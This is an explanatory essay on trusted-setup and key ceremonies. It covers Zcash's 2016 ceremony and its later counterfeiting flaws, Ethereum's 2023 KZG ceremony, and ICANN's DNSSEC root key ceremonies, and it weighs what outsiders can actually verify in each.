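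On the first evening, Peck's phone began playing audio from a video call among the Witnesses, which she had not joined. When Wilcox muted his microphone, the phone played only the other speaker's voice. When he unmuted it, his voice came through the phone slightly late, as if from a distant server. Then the sound stopped. A hacker in San Francisco examined the phone and found no explanation, and Wilcox sent it to a security firm.

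Peck asked Eran Tromer, who had once stolen a key from a laptop by recording the sounds it made, whether her phone could have done the same. He thought it extremely unlikely, because modern computers emit such sounds at frequencies that phones generally can't pick up, and because his attacks also involve sending the target carefully chosen messages, which the DVDs would have preserved. Tromer was a scientist at the company and had a stake in the answer, but other specialists can check his reasons. The incident also shows that witnesses bring risks, since the old, insecure phone was in the room because the organisers wanted an outsider there.

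The radio programme Radiolab covered the event in a podcast, *The Ceremony*, which reached people who would never read a transcript of hashes.

### Doubts among the participants

Shortly after the launch, Todd estimated a 50% to 90% chance that he had completed his part without being compromised, according to CoinDesk's *Zcash and the Art of Security Theater*. He added that only one of the six Witnesses had to succeed. If each independently had a 50% chance of success, the chance of all six failing would be 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. At 90% each, it would be one in a million.

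Todd later came to think that the six were not independent at all. In a talk, *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*, he pointed out that everyone started their compute node from the same disc image. It contained hundreds of megabytes of ready-made programs that nobody could reasonably take apart, and Todd said of his own part, "I didn't know what my compute node actually did." Anyone able to alter the underlying version of Linux that day could have controlled every node.

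The company had invited the public to rebuild the disc image from its source code and compare the results. Todd found a broken link in the instructions, which also called for the latest "stable" compiler instead of a numbered version. Anyone who followed them a few months later would get a different compiler, and the comparison would fail. He took this as a sign that the organisers cared less about checks by outsiders than about the story. He also apologised for contributing to that story with his 28-page account of the drive, which was entertaining but couldn't show what the software had done.

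Todd said he might now prefer a setup by one openly trusted party. That would be less secure, because six people with the same software are still harder to bribe or rob than one. But a single party would not give the public the impression of six independent safeguards.

NCC Group's findings were more favourable. The firm guarded its own compute node in Austin, examined it for signs of attack and tried to break into a duplicate. It also reviewed security footage and found no break-ins, according to cryptonewz's *Zcash audit finds no serious issues in launch ceremony security* (2017). Hinch called the computer "as secure as you're gonna get". For any future ceremony, he recommended listing every part in each machine, because a component such as a FireWire card can allow physical access to the memory.

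NCC Group was working for the company, but it also had a professional reputation to lose, and the one-honest-participant assumption requires only one clean station. But the station in Austin ran the same software as the other five. Locks and cameras can show that nobody tampered with the computer after it arrived, but Todd was worried about the disc that went into it.

Wilcox never claimed to have proof. He wrote that all six participants could have colluded and staged the whole event, including the video, as a "stage-magic trick". He trusted the others not to do so, but recognised that people who didn't know them might want additional safeguards. He also spoke to CoinDesk of a "half-life of doubt", meaning that confidence would grow as years passed without a hack and more money was at stake. This is weak evidence for a currency in which counterfeiting is invisible, because a thief could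 sell forged coins slowly and leave little sign of a hack.

### Powers of Tau

Zcash planned an upgrade called Sapling, which used a different proof system and needed new parameters. The Zcash Foundation, a separate non-profit, announced the first phase, Powers of Tau, in November 2017. It ended in early 2018, after 87 people had taken part. The company ran the second phase from May to August 2018 and accepted more than 90 contributions.

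More people could take part because the new protocol, unlike the 2016 one, let them leave as soon as they had contributed. Participants posted accounts of what they had done to a public mailing list. To get the trapdoor, an attacker would have had to compromise dozens of people over several months, instead of six in one weekend.

Some participants tried to outdo the foil-lined box. One contribution took its randomness from radioactive material from Chernobyl, which was a sound method because radioactive decay is unpredictable. Todd objected that it would be easy to tap the readings, and said that he had simply mashed the keys of his keyboard in 2016. Both methods protect against a faulty random-number program, but not against a computer that leaks the number afterwards. The Chernobyl material was probably the most memorable part of Powers of Tau for a lay audience, though it contributed much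 less to security than the other 86 participants did.

### An error in the published numbers

On 1 March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company, was in Curaçao for a conference and, according to *The infinite inflation glitch*, a post on the forum of the research group Vac, was preparing a talk about Zcash's ceremony. He noticed an error in a 2014 paper on which Zcash had based its proof system. Gabizon (2019) explains in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* that the paper had added redundant elements to the public parameters of an earlier system, and that these elements had to be kept secret. Anyone who had them and one valid proof could produce a proof of any other public statement.

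In a simplified example, the checker calculates one number from the public statement, such as the amount that a transaction releases, and adds a number supplied by the prover. The other checks depend only on the total. If the true statement gives 5 and the prover supplies 7, the total is 12. A forger can substitute a false statement that gives 3 and supply 9, and the total is still 12.

To prevent this, the system requires the prover to supply a companion number as well, which is the first one multiplied by a secret α. The setup publishes ready-made companions for the building blocks of the prover's number, so honest provers can combine them without knowing α. It should publish none for the building blocks of the public statement. The forger can copy 7α from the valid proof but needs 9α, and the missing 2α can come only from companions for the public statement. The 2014 design published those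 too. (In the real system, all these numbers are hidden in exponents, as in the previous section.)

The forger therefore never needed the trapdoor. Even if all the Witnesses had been honest, used perfect software and destroyed their computers, the result would have been equally unsafe, because the protocol instructed them to calculate and publish the dangerous elements. Anyone who checked the transcript would have confirmed that they had done so correctly.

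The error had been in print for four years. Experts had some warning, since Parno (2015), in *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK*, had already found a different flaw in the same family of proof systems. But few people were able to check the work. Slepak wrote in 2016 that he had asked several of the brightest people in the cryptocurrency world, and that none felt confident enough even to teach this kind of proof. Hardly any experts had checked the part that contained the error, so the lack of objections was weak evidence that it was sound.

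### The missing transcript

The company had posted the transcript of the 2016 ceremony online so that anybody could verify the setup, but the transcript contained the elements a counterfeiter needed. Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019) recounts how the company removed the transcript and, in its own words, "adopted and maintained a cover story" that somebody had deleted it by accident.

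At first, only Gabizon, Bowe, Wilcox and his brother Nathan, the chief technology officer, knew about the flaw. An emergency change would have attracted attention, so they included the repair in the Sapling upgrade. The company's announcement, *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, dates the fix to 28 October 2018 and the discovery to eleven months before the disclosure. *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2019) dates the disclosure to 5 February 2019. The company had alerted the teams behind two other affected currencies, Horizen and Komodo, in November. It did not warn the teams behind smaller ones, and at least one of those currencies, Bitcoin Private, apparently remained vulnerable when the news came out.

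Late in 2018, after the fix but before the disclosure, company staff discussed the transcript on the Zcash forum in a thread titled *Transcript from Sprout MPC Restored*. One of them wrote that it had been "deleted or cleared out" and that most people who had downloaded it had later discarded it because of its size. The company rebuilt it from the Witnesses' DVDs. According to the thread, the transcript cannot show that the six didn't collude, but it connects the hashes they had published to the parameters in use. Without it, somebody who had broken into a company laptop could have substituted their own parameters without anyone being able to tell.

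For several months, outsiders could not perform the ceremony's main check, and the company gave them a false reason. It had a strong argument for doing so, because telling the truth would have shown attackers where to look while users' money was still exposed. Miller, by then a board member of the Zcash Foundation, said the risk would have been much higher if they had spread the transcript more widely. But outsiders have only the word of the people involved for some facts about the ceremony, such as whether anyone kept a copy of a share. A cover story about the ceremony's record makes their word harder to accept, even if the motive was good.

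The company believes that nobody exploited the flaw, because very few people understood the cryptography well enough to do so and the team saw no unusually large transfers. The company conceded that it could not be certain.

### Counting the coins

When Wilcox described the ceremony in 2016, he warned that people might find ways to counterfeit Zcash that had nothing to do with the trapdoor, and he proposed a way for the public to measure the total supply. Zcash now does this with "turnstiles". The currency keeps its coins in separate pools, one for each generation of the technology and one for transparent payments. Transfers inside a private pool are hidden, but the amounts that enter and leave it are public. The network rejects any withdrawal that would bring the total taken out of a private pool above the total put in.

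Suppose users have put 100 coins into a pool, and a forger creates another 50 inside it. The turnstile lets only 100 leave. This protects the total supply of Zcash, but if the forger withdraws first, the honest owners will be unable to withdraw 50 of their coins. The turnstile reveals a forgery only when people try to withdraw more than the pool should contain. It works whether the cause is a leaked trapdoor, a mathematical error or a bug, and nobody has to trust a Witness.

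In March 2026, a researcher using AI found a bug that had put the original pool, Sprout, at risk since July 2020. *Security Disclosure* (Wilcox, Hopwood and colleagues, 2026) explains that zcashd, the older of the two main programs that run the network, had been skipping the check of Sprout proofs in new blocks. Miners add blocks to the chain, and a dishonest one could have emptied the pool. Sprout held about 25,000 of some 16.6 million coins, and the turnstile would have limited the loss to those 25,000.

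In this case, the developers could show that nobody had exploited the bug. The old proofs are still on the blockchain, and anyone can check them with Zebra, a separately written program that never had the bug. If someone had tried an attack after Zebra came into use in 2023, the two programs would have given different results and the network would have split. The 2016 ceremony had no such variety in its software, since all six stations ran the same disc.

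### A pool without a trusted setup

In May 2022, Zcash opened a new pool, Orchard, with a proof system called Halo 2. Blockhead's *Zcash founder discloses critical Orchard forgery flaw fixed by emergency hard fork* (2026) notes that Orchard was the first Zcash pool to need no trusted setup, a goal of the project for years. The Sapling pool from 2018, which relies on a setup, is still in operation. An update at the top of Slepak's old post says Zcash has got rid of the setup, but this is true only of Orchard.

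Orchard had a counterfeiting flaw of its own from the day it opened. Shielded Labs, one of the organisations that develop Zcash, had hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby to look for such flaws. He found this one on 29 May 2026 using Anthropic's model Opus 4.8, which had been released the day before. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) report in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that he wrote a working attack and created unlimited, undetectable coins on a private test network. Zcash suspended Orchard transactions on 2 June and resumed them a day later with a corrected program.

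This time the error was in the program that people make proofs about. BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) traces it to one missing constraint. At one step, the program let the prover enter a new value when it should have required the reuse of one from elsewhere in the calculation. This broke the link between a coin's address and the serial number that marks the coin as spent, so a forger could spend the same coin again under a different number.

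Rechecking old proofs helped with the March bug, but it doesn't help here because a forged Orchard proof would have satisfied the rules in force at the time. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby think an earlier attack is unlikely, since experts had missed the flaw for years and Hornby had AI tools that most attackers lacked. They also say that users should not have to rely on their assessment. Investors were less calm, as The Block reported in *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%*.

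Shielded Labs proposed opening another pool and making all Orchard coins pass through a turnstile to enter it. If more coins tried to leave Orchard than had entered it, everyone would know that some were forged. A forum user objected that a forger could move the fake coins first and leave honest owners with the loss. The count could also miss forged coins if some owners had lost their keys, because forged coins could take the place of those that never moved. Shielded Labs has begun work on a mathematical proof that the Orchard program contains no more errors of this kind.

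## The Ethereum KZG ceremony of 2023

In January 2023, the blockchain Ethereum began the largest trusted setup so far. Its parameters support KZG commitments to "blobs", a cheap form of temporary storage from an upgrade called EIP-4844. Services called rollups process transactions outside the main blockchain and publish records of them in blobs. Someone who could forge proofs could make false data appear to match a commitment, which could stall a rollup and leave its users' money stuck.

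A leaked trapdoor would still do less harm than one in Zcash. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), an evaluation of the threat that quantum computers pose to Bitcoin and Ethereum, treats a broken KZG scheme as a danger to data availability rather than a route to theft. The danger to any one blob also lasts only about 18 days, because the network then discards the blob.

The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the blockchain's development, organised the ceremony. Two of its organisers, Carl Beekhuizen and Trent Van Epps, explained on the podcast Zero Knowledge why they had not reused an earlier project's parameters. Ethereum needed a particular elliptic curve and lists of an exact length, because a list's length limits how much data anyone can commit to. Van Epps said he would have wanted a new ceremony even if another project's parameters had fitted perfectly, because Ethereum's users might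 have had no chance to join the other ceremony and so no way to verify how its organisers had run it. He saw the chance to take part as one of the things that would make the parameters acceptable.

### From the lobby to the receipt

Most participants used the Foundation's website, signing in with an Ethereum account or an account on GitHub, where programmers share code. The website then made each person's secret from snapshots of the mouse pointer's position, some typed text, and random numbers that the browser generated. The organisers encouraged people to mash the keyboard so that they wouldn't remember what they had typed. A sound browser's random numbers would have been enough on their own, but the mouse positions and text gave participants something to do and added protection in case those numbers were predictable.

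Participants next waited in a "lobby" with no queue. Each browser checked with the Foundation's server about every 30 seconds and got a turn if nobody else was contributing. Some people waited five minutes, while others who had arrived much earlier were still waiting. Almost 4,000 people were in the lobby when Beekhuizen and Van Epps recorded the podcast, a few days after the launch. Browsers also tend to put inactive tabs to sleep, which logged people out and sent them back to the start. This had happened several times to Kobi Gurkan, the podcast's co-host, who had helped run an earlier trusted setup. He rejoined the lobby just before the recording and was still there when it ended.

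When a participant's turn came, their browser downloaded the current lists, mixed in their secret and sent back the result in about 12 to 15 seconds. The *KZG Ceremony Specs* required four lists, the shortest with 4,096 elements and the longest with 32,768, and each list had its own trapdoor. These lists are short for a trusted setup, which is the main reason so many people could take part. Van Epps called this luck and said the turnout was more impressive at ceremonies where people had to pass around several gigabytes.

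People who signed in with an Ethereum account could also sign their contribution, which lets anyone check that the account's owner made it. They could later claim a commemorative digital token with the hash of the finished transcript in its border.

### What a dishonest sequencer could do

A server called the sequencer ordered the contributions. Earlier ceremonies had used the word "coordinator", but Beekhuizen felt that this suggested somebody controlling the process in the background. The sequencer checked each contribution, added it to the transcript and passed the new lists to the next person. It never received the participants' secrets, and if it had altered a contribution, the transcript would have failed the public checks.

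However, a dishonest operator of the sequencer could have turned people away. In the worst case, the operator could have rejected every honest participant, filled the transcript with their own contributions, and so known the trapdoor. A participant can rule out this worst case by finding their own contribution in the transcript. Somebody who didn't take part can look for signatures from accounts whose owners they know and trust. Contributions through GitHub carry no such signature, so outsiders have to trust the sequencer's record of who made them.

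The organisers considered replacing the server with a program on the blockchain, as Nikolaenko and colleagues had proposed, but even these short lists were too big for that. Van Epps estimated that the ceremony would have used the network's entire capacity for about four months.

### Counting contributions

The ceremony lasted 208 days, from 13 January to 8 August 2023, and received 141,416 contributions, or one every two minutes on average. According to the Ethereum Foundation's closing record, 132,021 of them (93.36%) came through Ethereum accounts and the other 9,395 through GitHub. The transcript is 242 MB, and participants have claimed more than 76,000 of the commemorative tokens.

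To discourage spam, the organisers admitted only Ethereum accounts that had sent a minimum number of transactions before the ceremony began. They changed the minimum as the crowd grew and shrank.

| Period in 2023 | Earlier transactions required |
|---|---|
| 13 January to 13 March | 3 |
| 13 March to 1 April | No new logins, but people in the lobby could finish |
| 1 to 16 April | Special contributions only |
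| 16 to 25 April | 128 |
| 25 April to 8 May | 64 |
| 8 to 25 May | 32 |
| 25 May to 27 June | 16 |
| 27 June to the end | 8 |

These rules did not stop people from contributing more than once. The Foundation acknowledges that many contributions came from sets of linked accounts, each controlled by a single person or group, and advises against using the transcript as a list of unique people. Some repeat contributors were probably hoping for an airdrop, a free handout of tokens that cryptocurrency projects sometimes give to early users, although nobody had promised one. Only transactions from before the launch counted, so they could not open new accounts to contribute again, but those who already had many old accounts could use them all. Beekhuizen said the organisers had deliberately set the first requirement low because they preferred some duplicates to shutting out newer users.

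Duplicate contributions don't weaken the parameters. If one person contributes a hundred secrets and keeps them all, an attacker still needs everybody else's. But other participants had to share the lobby with the extra accounts. The organisers also blocked accounts that contacted the server too often, and they had to clear the block list four times because it included honest people.

The duplicates weaken claims about participation. The Foundation's record describes the ceremony as the largest of its kind "by number of participants", but the organisers counted contributions, not people. The claim is still very probably true. Even if each person contributed ten times on average, about 14,000 people took part, compared with 87 in Zcash's Powers of Tau. But the count of 141,416 contributions is weak evidence of how many people trusted the process, because it includes duplicates and because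 anyone who came for an airdrop had no need to care whether the setup was secure.

### Many programs and one popular website

Beekhuizen argued that a conspiracy of all the participants was already implausible after 7,000 contributions, and that the remaining worry was a bug common to all the programs or a mistake in the cryptography. The organisers did more than their predecessors to address this problem of common-cause failure. They wrote a specification before any code and invited others to write their own programs from it. The Ethereum Foundation's *KZG Summoning Ceremony Timeline* offered up to $10,000 for a complete program. According to the launch announcement, some people wrote one in an afternoon.

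The closing record lists seven independent command-line programs in five programming languages, whereas Zcash's first ceremony had relied on one program. But four of the seven used the same library, blst, for their elliptic-curve arithmetic. Van Epps also said that most people seemed to be using the Foundation's website. A fault there could have exposed most of the secrets at once, but not the secret of somebody who used the Java program. The few who avoided the website therefore made a disproportionately large contribution to security.

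Two firms audited the software before the launch. SECBIT Labs examined whether the cryptographic code followed the specification. Its *KZG10 Ceremony audit report* lists a medium-level risk that certain errors could crash the program. It also lists a failure to specify exact versions of the outside code the program used, which resembles the gap Peter Todd had found in Zcash's instructions. The developers fixed both. Sigma Prime checked that the sequencer would not crash or shut people out by accident. It also audited the website's code, and the Foundation kept the audited version available after making small changes to the main one.

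### A satellite, an explosion and forty musicians

From 1 to 16 April, the organisers closed the ceremony to the general public and accepted 14 "special contributions". Each contributor had a four-hour slot and didn't have to wait in the lobby (Beekhuizen and Van Epps, 2023, *KZG Ceremony Special Contributions*, and accompanying planning notes). The Ethereum Foundation's *KZG Ceremony Special Contributions* (2023) describes how a company called Cryptosat computed its contribution aboard a satellite. The Mach34 Team detonated four pounds of explosive, used the tremor as a source of randomness and then destroyed the storage media with a rifle. In New York, 40 people spent a day making an album of music while four air-gapped laptops picked up the sound through their microphones.

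The Foundation gave three reasons for this. Isolated machines are harder to spy on, unusual equipment and sources of randomness make a shared fault less likely, and a dishonest organiser would find it hard to fake well-documented contributions by large groups or by people with reputations to lose. The last reason is the most useful to outsiders, because a dishonest sequencer could have created thousands of fake accounts but would have struggled to fake a contribution by 40 New Yorkers who remember spending a day together.

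The satellite protects against a different danger, theft of the secret. According to BitDegree, Cryptosat's founder argued that extracting data from a machine in space is practically impossible. That is a good reason to think nobody stole the secret from the satellite, but the public still has to rely on Cryptosat's account of what the satellite was running.

Two of the most spectacular contributions, the satellite and a 3D-printed marble machine, ran the same program, one of two that the organisers recommended. Two plainer contributions added more variety to the software because they were new ceremony programs, one written entirely in JavaScript and the other in Swift for Apple's mobile devices.

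### Summoning Dankshard

The Ethereum Foundation deliberately made the ceremony theatrical. Its *KZG Ceremony Grant Round* (2022) described the event as a "coordinated public ritual" a month before it began. The launch announcement, *Announcing the KZG Ceremony*, uses the same phrase and opens with a legend about travellers who suffer from high fees and must summon a being called DankShard. The name is a pun on danksharding, the larger plan for cheap storage that begins with EIP-4844. The ceremony website also refers to "whispers from the shadows" and a powerful spirit.

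The project's code repository, *KZG Ceremony*, lists "a meaningful narrative in a simple interface" and an easily audited transcript among its design aims. The timeline says the special period would let people "make a performance out of their contribution". Van Epps said on the podcast that he and his colleagues preferred the word "ceremony" to "trusted setup" because anyone with a browser could join, unlike the "6 people in a hotel room in Colorado" of Zcash's early days, though only some of the six were in Colorado. The announcement told readers that, beyond its technical result, their participation would help maintain the community's ideals.

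None of this was deceptive, since nobody had to believe in the spirit and the announcement explained plainly what would have to go wrong for the setup to fail. But the story gave people a reason to feel they belonged without teaching them why the mathematics worked. Consensys' *KZG Ceremony Participate and Help Build Ethereum*, an explainer from a large Ethereum software company, compared the ceremony to a secret club in which "everyone involved is assumed to be trustworthy". This is backwards, because if the setup needed everyone to be trustworthy, each of the 141,416 contributions would have made it less secure. If a company in the industry could make this mistake, many of the people who moved their mouse around the website probably didn't understand the setup either.

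### What people could check

Blockworks wrote in *100,000 Addresses Are Helping Ethereum Scale* that participants had to trust only themselves and would get nothing in return "except for peace of mind". The claim about trust is nearly right for somebody who wrote their own program and ran it on a clean computer. People who used the website also trusted the Foundation's code to discard their secret. They could have read that code, but Van Epps acknowledged that "the average contributor is just opening the browser".

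After the ceremony, anyone could check the transcript using the website or a separate program. The software compares the transcript's hash with the published one and repeats the checks on every contribution. People who had signed their contributions could confirm that they were included, but could not check whether any other participant had destroyed their secret.

Van Epps also worried about the finished file. He imagined Beekhuizen turning malicious and handing over a false one, which the teams behind Ethereum's software might include without checking. He hoped that many people would run the checks and say so publicly. The planning notes leave open whether every participant should confirm that the right file had gone into Ethereum's software, or whether a few would be enough. The attacks that Baghery later described are an argument for having every participant check. The Foundation rewarded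 people who completed the checks with a token, but its closing record gives no figure for how many did.

Participation was open mainly to people who already used Ethereum or wrote software. GitHub accounts also needed an established history, and the website did not work on phones. People who first used Ethereum after August 2023 rely on parameters they had no chance to contribute to. Beekhuizen noted that adding further contributions to the lists would be easy, but the network would then have to adopt the new lists.

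People who don't use Ethereum gained very little from the ceremony. Other projects can reuse its parameters, and the developer notes *Re-using KZG ceremony* explain how to extract them from the transcript, but Beekhuizen thought the parameters were unlikely to be useful for anything except KZG commitments. Non-users can check the transcript like anyone else. If they don't, they can accept the result only on indirect evidence, which consists of the different programs, the well-documented contributors, and the absence of any flaw known to have been found by an expert. They also need less reassurance, since they don't depend on the parameters.

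### Plans to replace the parameters

The parameters came into use in March 2024 and have since become more important. Validators, the computers that approve new blocks, originally downloaded every blob in full, so nobody could fool them about whether the data existed. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper from Google Quantum AI, explains that validators now download small random pieces and use KZG proofs to check that each piece belongs to the blob. Someone who can forge these proofs could therefore convince validators that a blob is available when nobody can reconstruct it, and could demand a ransom from the rollup that needs it.

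The same paper points out that an attacker with a large quantum computer would have to calculate the trapdoor only once and could then sell it to people without one. Ethereum's official page *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* claims that one honest participant keeps the setup secure even against quantum computers. This is wrong, because such an attacker could calculate the trapdoor from the public parameters without knowing any participant's secret.

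Ethereum plans to replace KZG commitments. Buterin said in July 2026 that a quantum-safe solution for blobs had "become urgent", LCX reported. In September, the Foundation's protocol team set December 2029 as the deadline for protecting the whole base layer, including blobs. According to Unchained, the team will keep that date at least until it reviews the progress of quantum computing in January 2027. The team is considering two kinds of replacement, one based on hash functions and the other on mathematical structures called lattices. Hash-based commitments have no trapdoor, so if Ethereum chooses them, it will not need another ceremony.

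## The DNSSEC root key ceremonies

ICANN held its first key ceremony for the internet's name system in June 2010. The root key goes back into a safe after each ceremony, so witnesses need evidence of what happened to it between ceremonies as well as during the one they attend.

### From the root to a web address

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as www.example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. A program called a resolver, which internet providers usually run for their customers, looks up these addresses. It contacts the root servers to find the servers for .org, then contacts those to find the servers for example.org, which supply the address. In the original design of the 1980s, the resolver had no reliable way to tell a genuine answer from a false one inserted in transit.

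DNSSEC is a set of security extensions that adds digital signatures to DNS records. The root zone is a file that lists the top-level domains, such as .org and .br, with a hash of each signed domain's key. The .org zone in turn contains a hash of the key for example.org. Verisign signs the root zone with a zone signing key (ZSK), and IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, signs the ZSK with the key signing key (KSK). The resolver already has the public half of the KSK, known as the trust anchor, so it can check every link from the KSK to the ZSK, to the key for .org, and on down to the address.

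Using two keys lets Verisign sign changes to the root zone at any time while the KSK stays offline for months. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) bars anyone who helps control one key from helping to control the other.

Someone who stole the KSK could sign a ZSK of their own, use it to sign a false key for .org, and then forge the address of any website or mail server whose name ends in .org. The same method would work for every other domain. But the theft would change nothing on the real root servers, so the thief would have to get the forged answers to the victims, for instance by controlling part of a network. Browsers' separate check of website certificates would be a further obstacle. The thief could deceive selected people this way, but not switch off the internet. Many people are exposed to forged answers even without a theft, because their resolvers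 don't check DNSSEC signatures.

### An afternoon in Culpeper

Ceremony 63 took place on 12 November 2026 in Culpeper, Virginia, at one of ICANN's two secure facilities; the other is in El Segundo, California. Its purpose was to sign the ZSK for the first quarter of 2027. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), it was scheduled to run from 1 p.m. to 5:30 p.m. IANA kept the following day free in case something went wrong.

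The script for each ceremony follows IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022). Participants pass through three outer layers of security to reach the ceremony room. A cage accessible only from this room contains two safes, one for the HSMs and one for the credentials that activate them. Nobody may be alone in the room or the cage. The ceremony administrator performs most of the steps and can enter the cage only with an internal witness. The witness is a staff member who checks each step against the script and records any deviation.

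| Role | What the person controls | Number needed to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | A guard key that fits every deposit box | 1 |
| Internal witness | Entry to the cage, jointly with the administrator | 2 |
| Controller of the equipment safe | The combination of the safe with the HSMs | 1 of 2 |
| Controller of the credentials safe | The combination of the safe with the deposit boxes | 1 of 2 |
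| Crypto officer | The other key to one deposit box | 3 of 7 |
| Recovery key share holder | One share of a key that decrypts the backups | None |

IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* also requires an outside auditor, a representative of Verisign and several support staff to attend. Members of the public and the press can apply to watch from inside the room.

The two controllers open the safes. Each crypto officer then unlocks a deposit box together with the administrator and takes out a credential, such as a smart card, in a tamper-evident bag. The officers check the bags for damage and compare their serial numbers with the records, which should let them notice if someone has opened a box since the last ceremony.

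The signing computer starts from a prepared disc image, and the participants check that its hash matches the one IANA has published. Anyone can download the image, which is about 670 MB in its latest version, and calculate the hash themselves. As with the Zcash discs, a match doesn't show that the file is harmless.

To activate the HSM, three crypto officers present their credentials one after another, and they have to stay for as long as it is active. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN for all smart cards to "11223344". Because the policy is public, the PIN protects nothing, and security depends on who can get hold of the cards.

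The administrator then loads the file that Verisign wants signed. Verisign prepares it a month or two in advance, as CircleID explains, and divides the quarter into nine slots of ten days. Before the ceremony, IANA checks the file's hash with Verisign through a separate channel, such as by telephone. At the ceremony, either a Verisign representative reads out the hash or the software checks that the file follows on from the previous quarter's. The HSM signs one set of keys for each slot. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so consecutive signatures overlap, and Verisign can run the root zone for the whole quarter without the KSK.

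In November, IANA was replacing the KSK, so the HSM signed four alternative series. One moves the replacement to its next phase, one extends the current phase, and two let IANA back out. The log time stamps show that all four signings started within 15 minutes. Participants spent the rest of the afternoon getting the equipment out, checking it and putting it back.

Before anyone can leave, the equipment and credentials must go back into the safes in new bags that the participants have signed and sealed. IANA later publishes the script with the internal witness's notes, footage from three cameras, and the logs of the computer, the signing software and the HSM. It also streams the ceremony live and keeps the recording online. The published materials don't include viewing figures.

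An expert can compare the logs with the keys that appear in the root zone and look for a signature that nobody announced. This check depends on the HSM having recorded everything it did.

### The odds of a conspiracy

The practice statement requires at least seven people in four roles to reach and activate an HSM. It claims the chance of finding a group willing to collude is less than one in a million, assuming 5% of the people in trusted roles are dishonest.

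The calculation is easy to reconstruct for the normal route. Suppose a facility has two administrators, two internal witnesses, two controllers for each safe and seven crypto officers. The chance that at least one person in a pair is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The chance that three or more of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. A conspiracy needs a dishonest person from each of the four pairs and three dishonest officers, so its probability is

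0.0975⁴ × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00000034,

or about one in three million. But if the facility could call on four administrators and four internal witnesses, the probability would rise to about one in 800,000, which misses the target. More people would be able to fill each role, and a conspirator would need only one of them. In a trusted setup, by contrast, every extra participant is another person whom the conspirators need.

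The figure also assumes that people are dishonest independently of one another. Only the three crypto officers come from outside the organization. The administrators, internal witnesses and safe controllers are all staff, so their employer, or a government with power over it, could pressure them all together.

In an emergency, ICANN could use the key without the officers. Olaf Kolkman, who witnessed ceremony 23 and described it for the Internet Society, explained that the HSMs and the cards are in the same building for this reason. ICANN's staff would drill open the deposit boxes, tear the bags and activate an HSM with the cards and the PIN, which is public.

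Three officers therefore can't physically prevent ICANN from using the key without them, but they would probably find out at the next ceremony, when they would see a drilled lock or a torn bag. Kolkman expected ICANN to be open about any emergency access but wanted to verify that none had taken place. After ceremony 23, he testified publicly that he had examined the safe and the bags and found no sign of intrusion, and that two departures from the script did not worry him.

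This is better evidence than burning a laptop, because a break-in would have left the boxes or bags looking different. Its strength depends on how hard the bags are to copy and how carefully the officers look. Bags can fail, and IANA's procedure calls for replacing those with visible wear or known vulnerabilities when a recovery share changes hands.

### The community's representatives

The crypto officers and recovery key share holders are called Trusted Community Representatives. In its *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives*, IANA says it invites recognised members of the DNS technical community to take part because it hopes to "improve confidence and acceptance" of DNSSEC in the wider internet community. IANA also describes the representatives as one of several layers of protection for the key.

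Candidates for Trusted Community Representative send IANA a statement of interest, and IANA chooses among them when a place becomes free. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, candidates should know how internet registries, technical standards and policymaking work. They must speak English, serve without pay and have no affiliation with ICANN or Verisign. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the current representatives by name, including officers from Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic and the United States.

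A crypto officer travels to one or two ceremonies a year and passes a new background check every five years, according to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. Officers must always have valid travel documents, including a US visa if they need one, because IANA could call an emergency ceremony with 48 to 72 hours' notice.

The representatives can refuse to take part because, according to IANA's procedure, no contract binds them to their duties. An officer can stay home, withhold a key or decline to vouch for a ceremony. If five of the seven officers at a facility withheld their keys, the remaining two could not activate an HSM. However, the procedure lets staff force open a deposit box when its key is unavailable and enrol a new officer. If something unexpected happens during a ceremony, the administrator alone decides what to do, after consulting the internal witness. The officers have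 no formal veto, and their strongest sanction is to tell other people what they saw.

An officer writing for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, makes the stronger claim that the HSM "cannot work without us" and that this guarantees the community monitors what happens to the root. This is true of a normal ceremony but not of the emergency that Kolkman described.

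IANA also chooses the representatives who witness its own ceremonies, and it draws them from a professional community in which many people know one another. This limits how much their presence can prove to a sceptic. A lay person, though, would be a poor judge of whether the ceremony had gone properly. The representatives also have reputations among the engineers who run resolvers, who are the people most likely to know their names.

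Another officer raises a different concern in *Signing the root in public* (2025), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry. Both facilities are in the United States, so the US government could stop foreign representatives from reaching them. The officer suggests considering another facility, perhaps near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore, to make the system more resilient and more legitimate worldwide. Filming the ceremonies does not address this concern, which is about who has power over the facilities.

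### The seven people who control the internet

IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) shows that there have been 21 representatives from the beginning. The popular legend that seven people hold the keys to the internet probably takes its number from the seven crypto officers at each facility or from the seven recovery key share holders. Seven also happens to be the smallest number of people who can activate an HSM by the normal route, but four of those are staff.

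None of the officers carries a copy of the root key. The officer who wrote for LACNIC explains that the so-called key to the internet opens a box containing a smart card. The box is inside a safe. The officer doesn't know the safe's combination, and the person who knows it can't open the box.

The recovery key share holders keep their shares in bank vaults or similar places around the world. Any five of them can reconstruct a key that decrypts the backups of the KSK. But the encrypted backups are in ICANN's safes, so five share holders could not recover the KSK without access to them.

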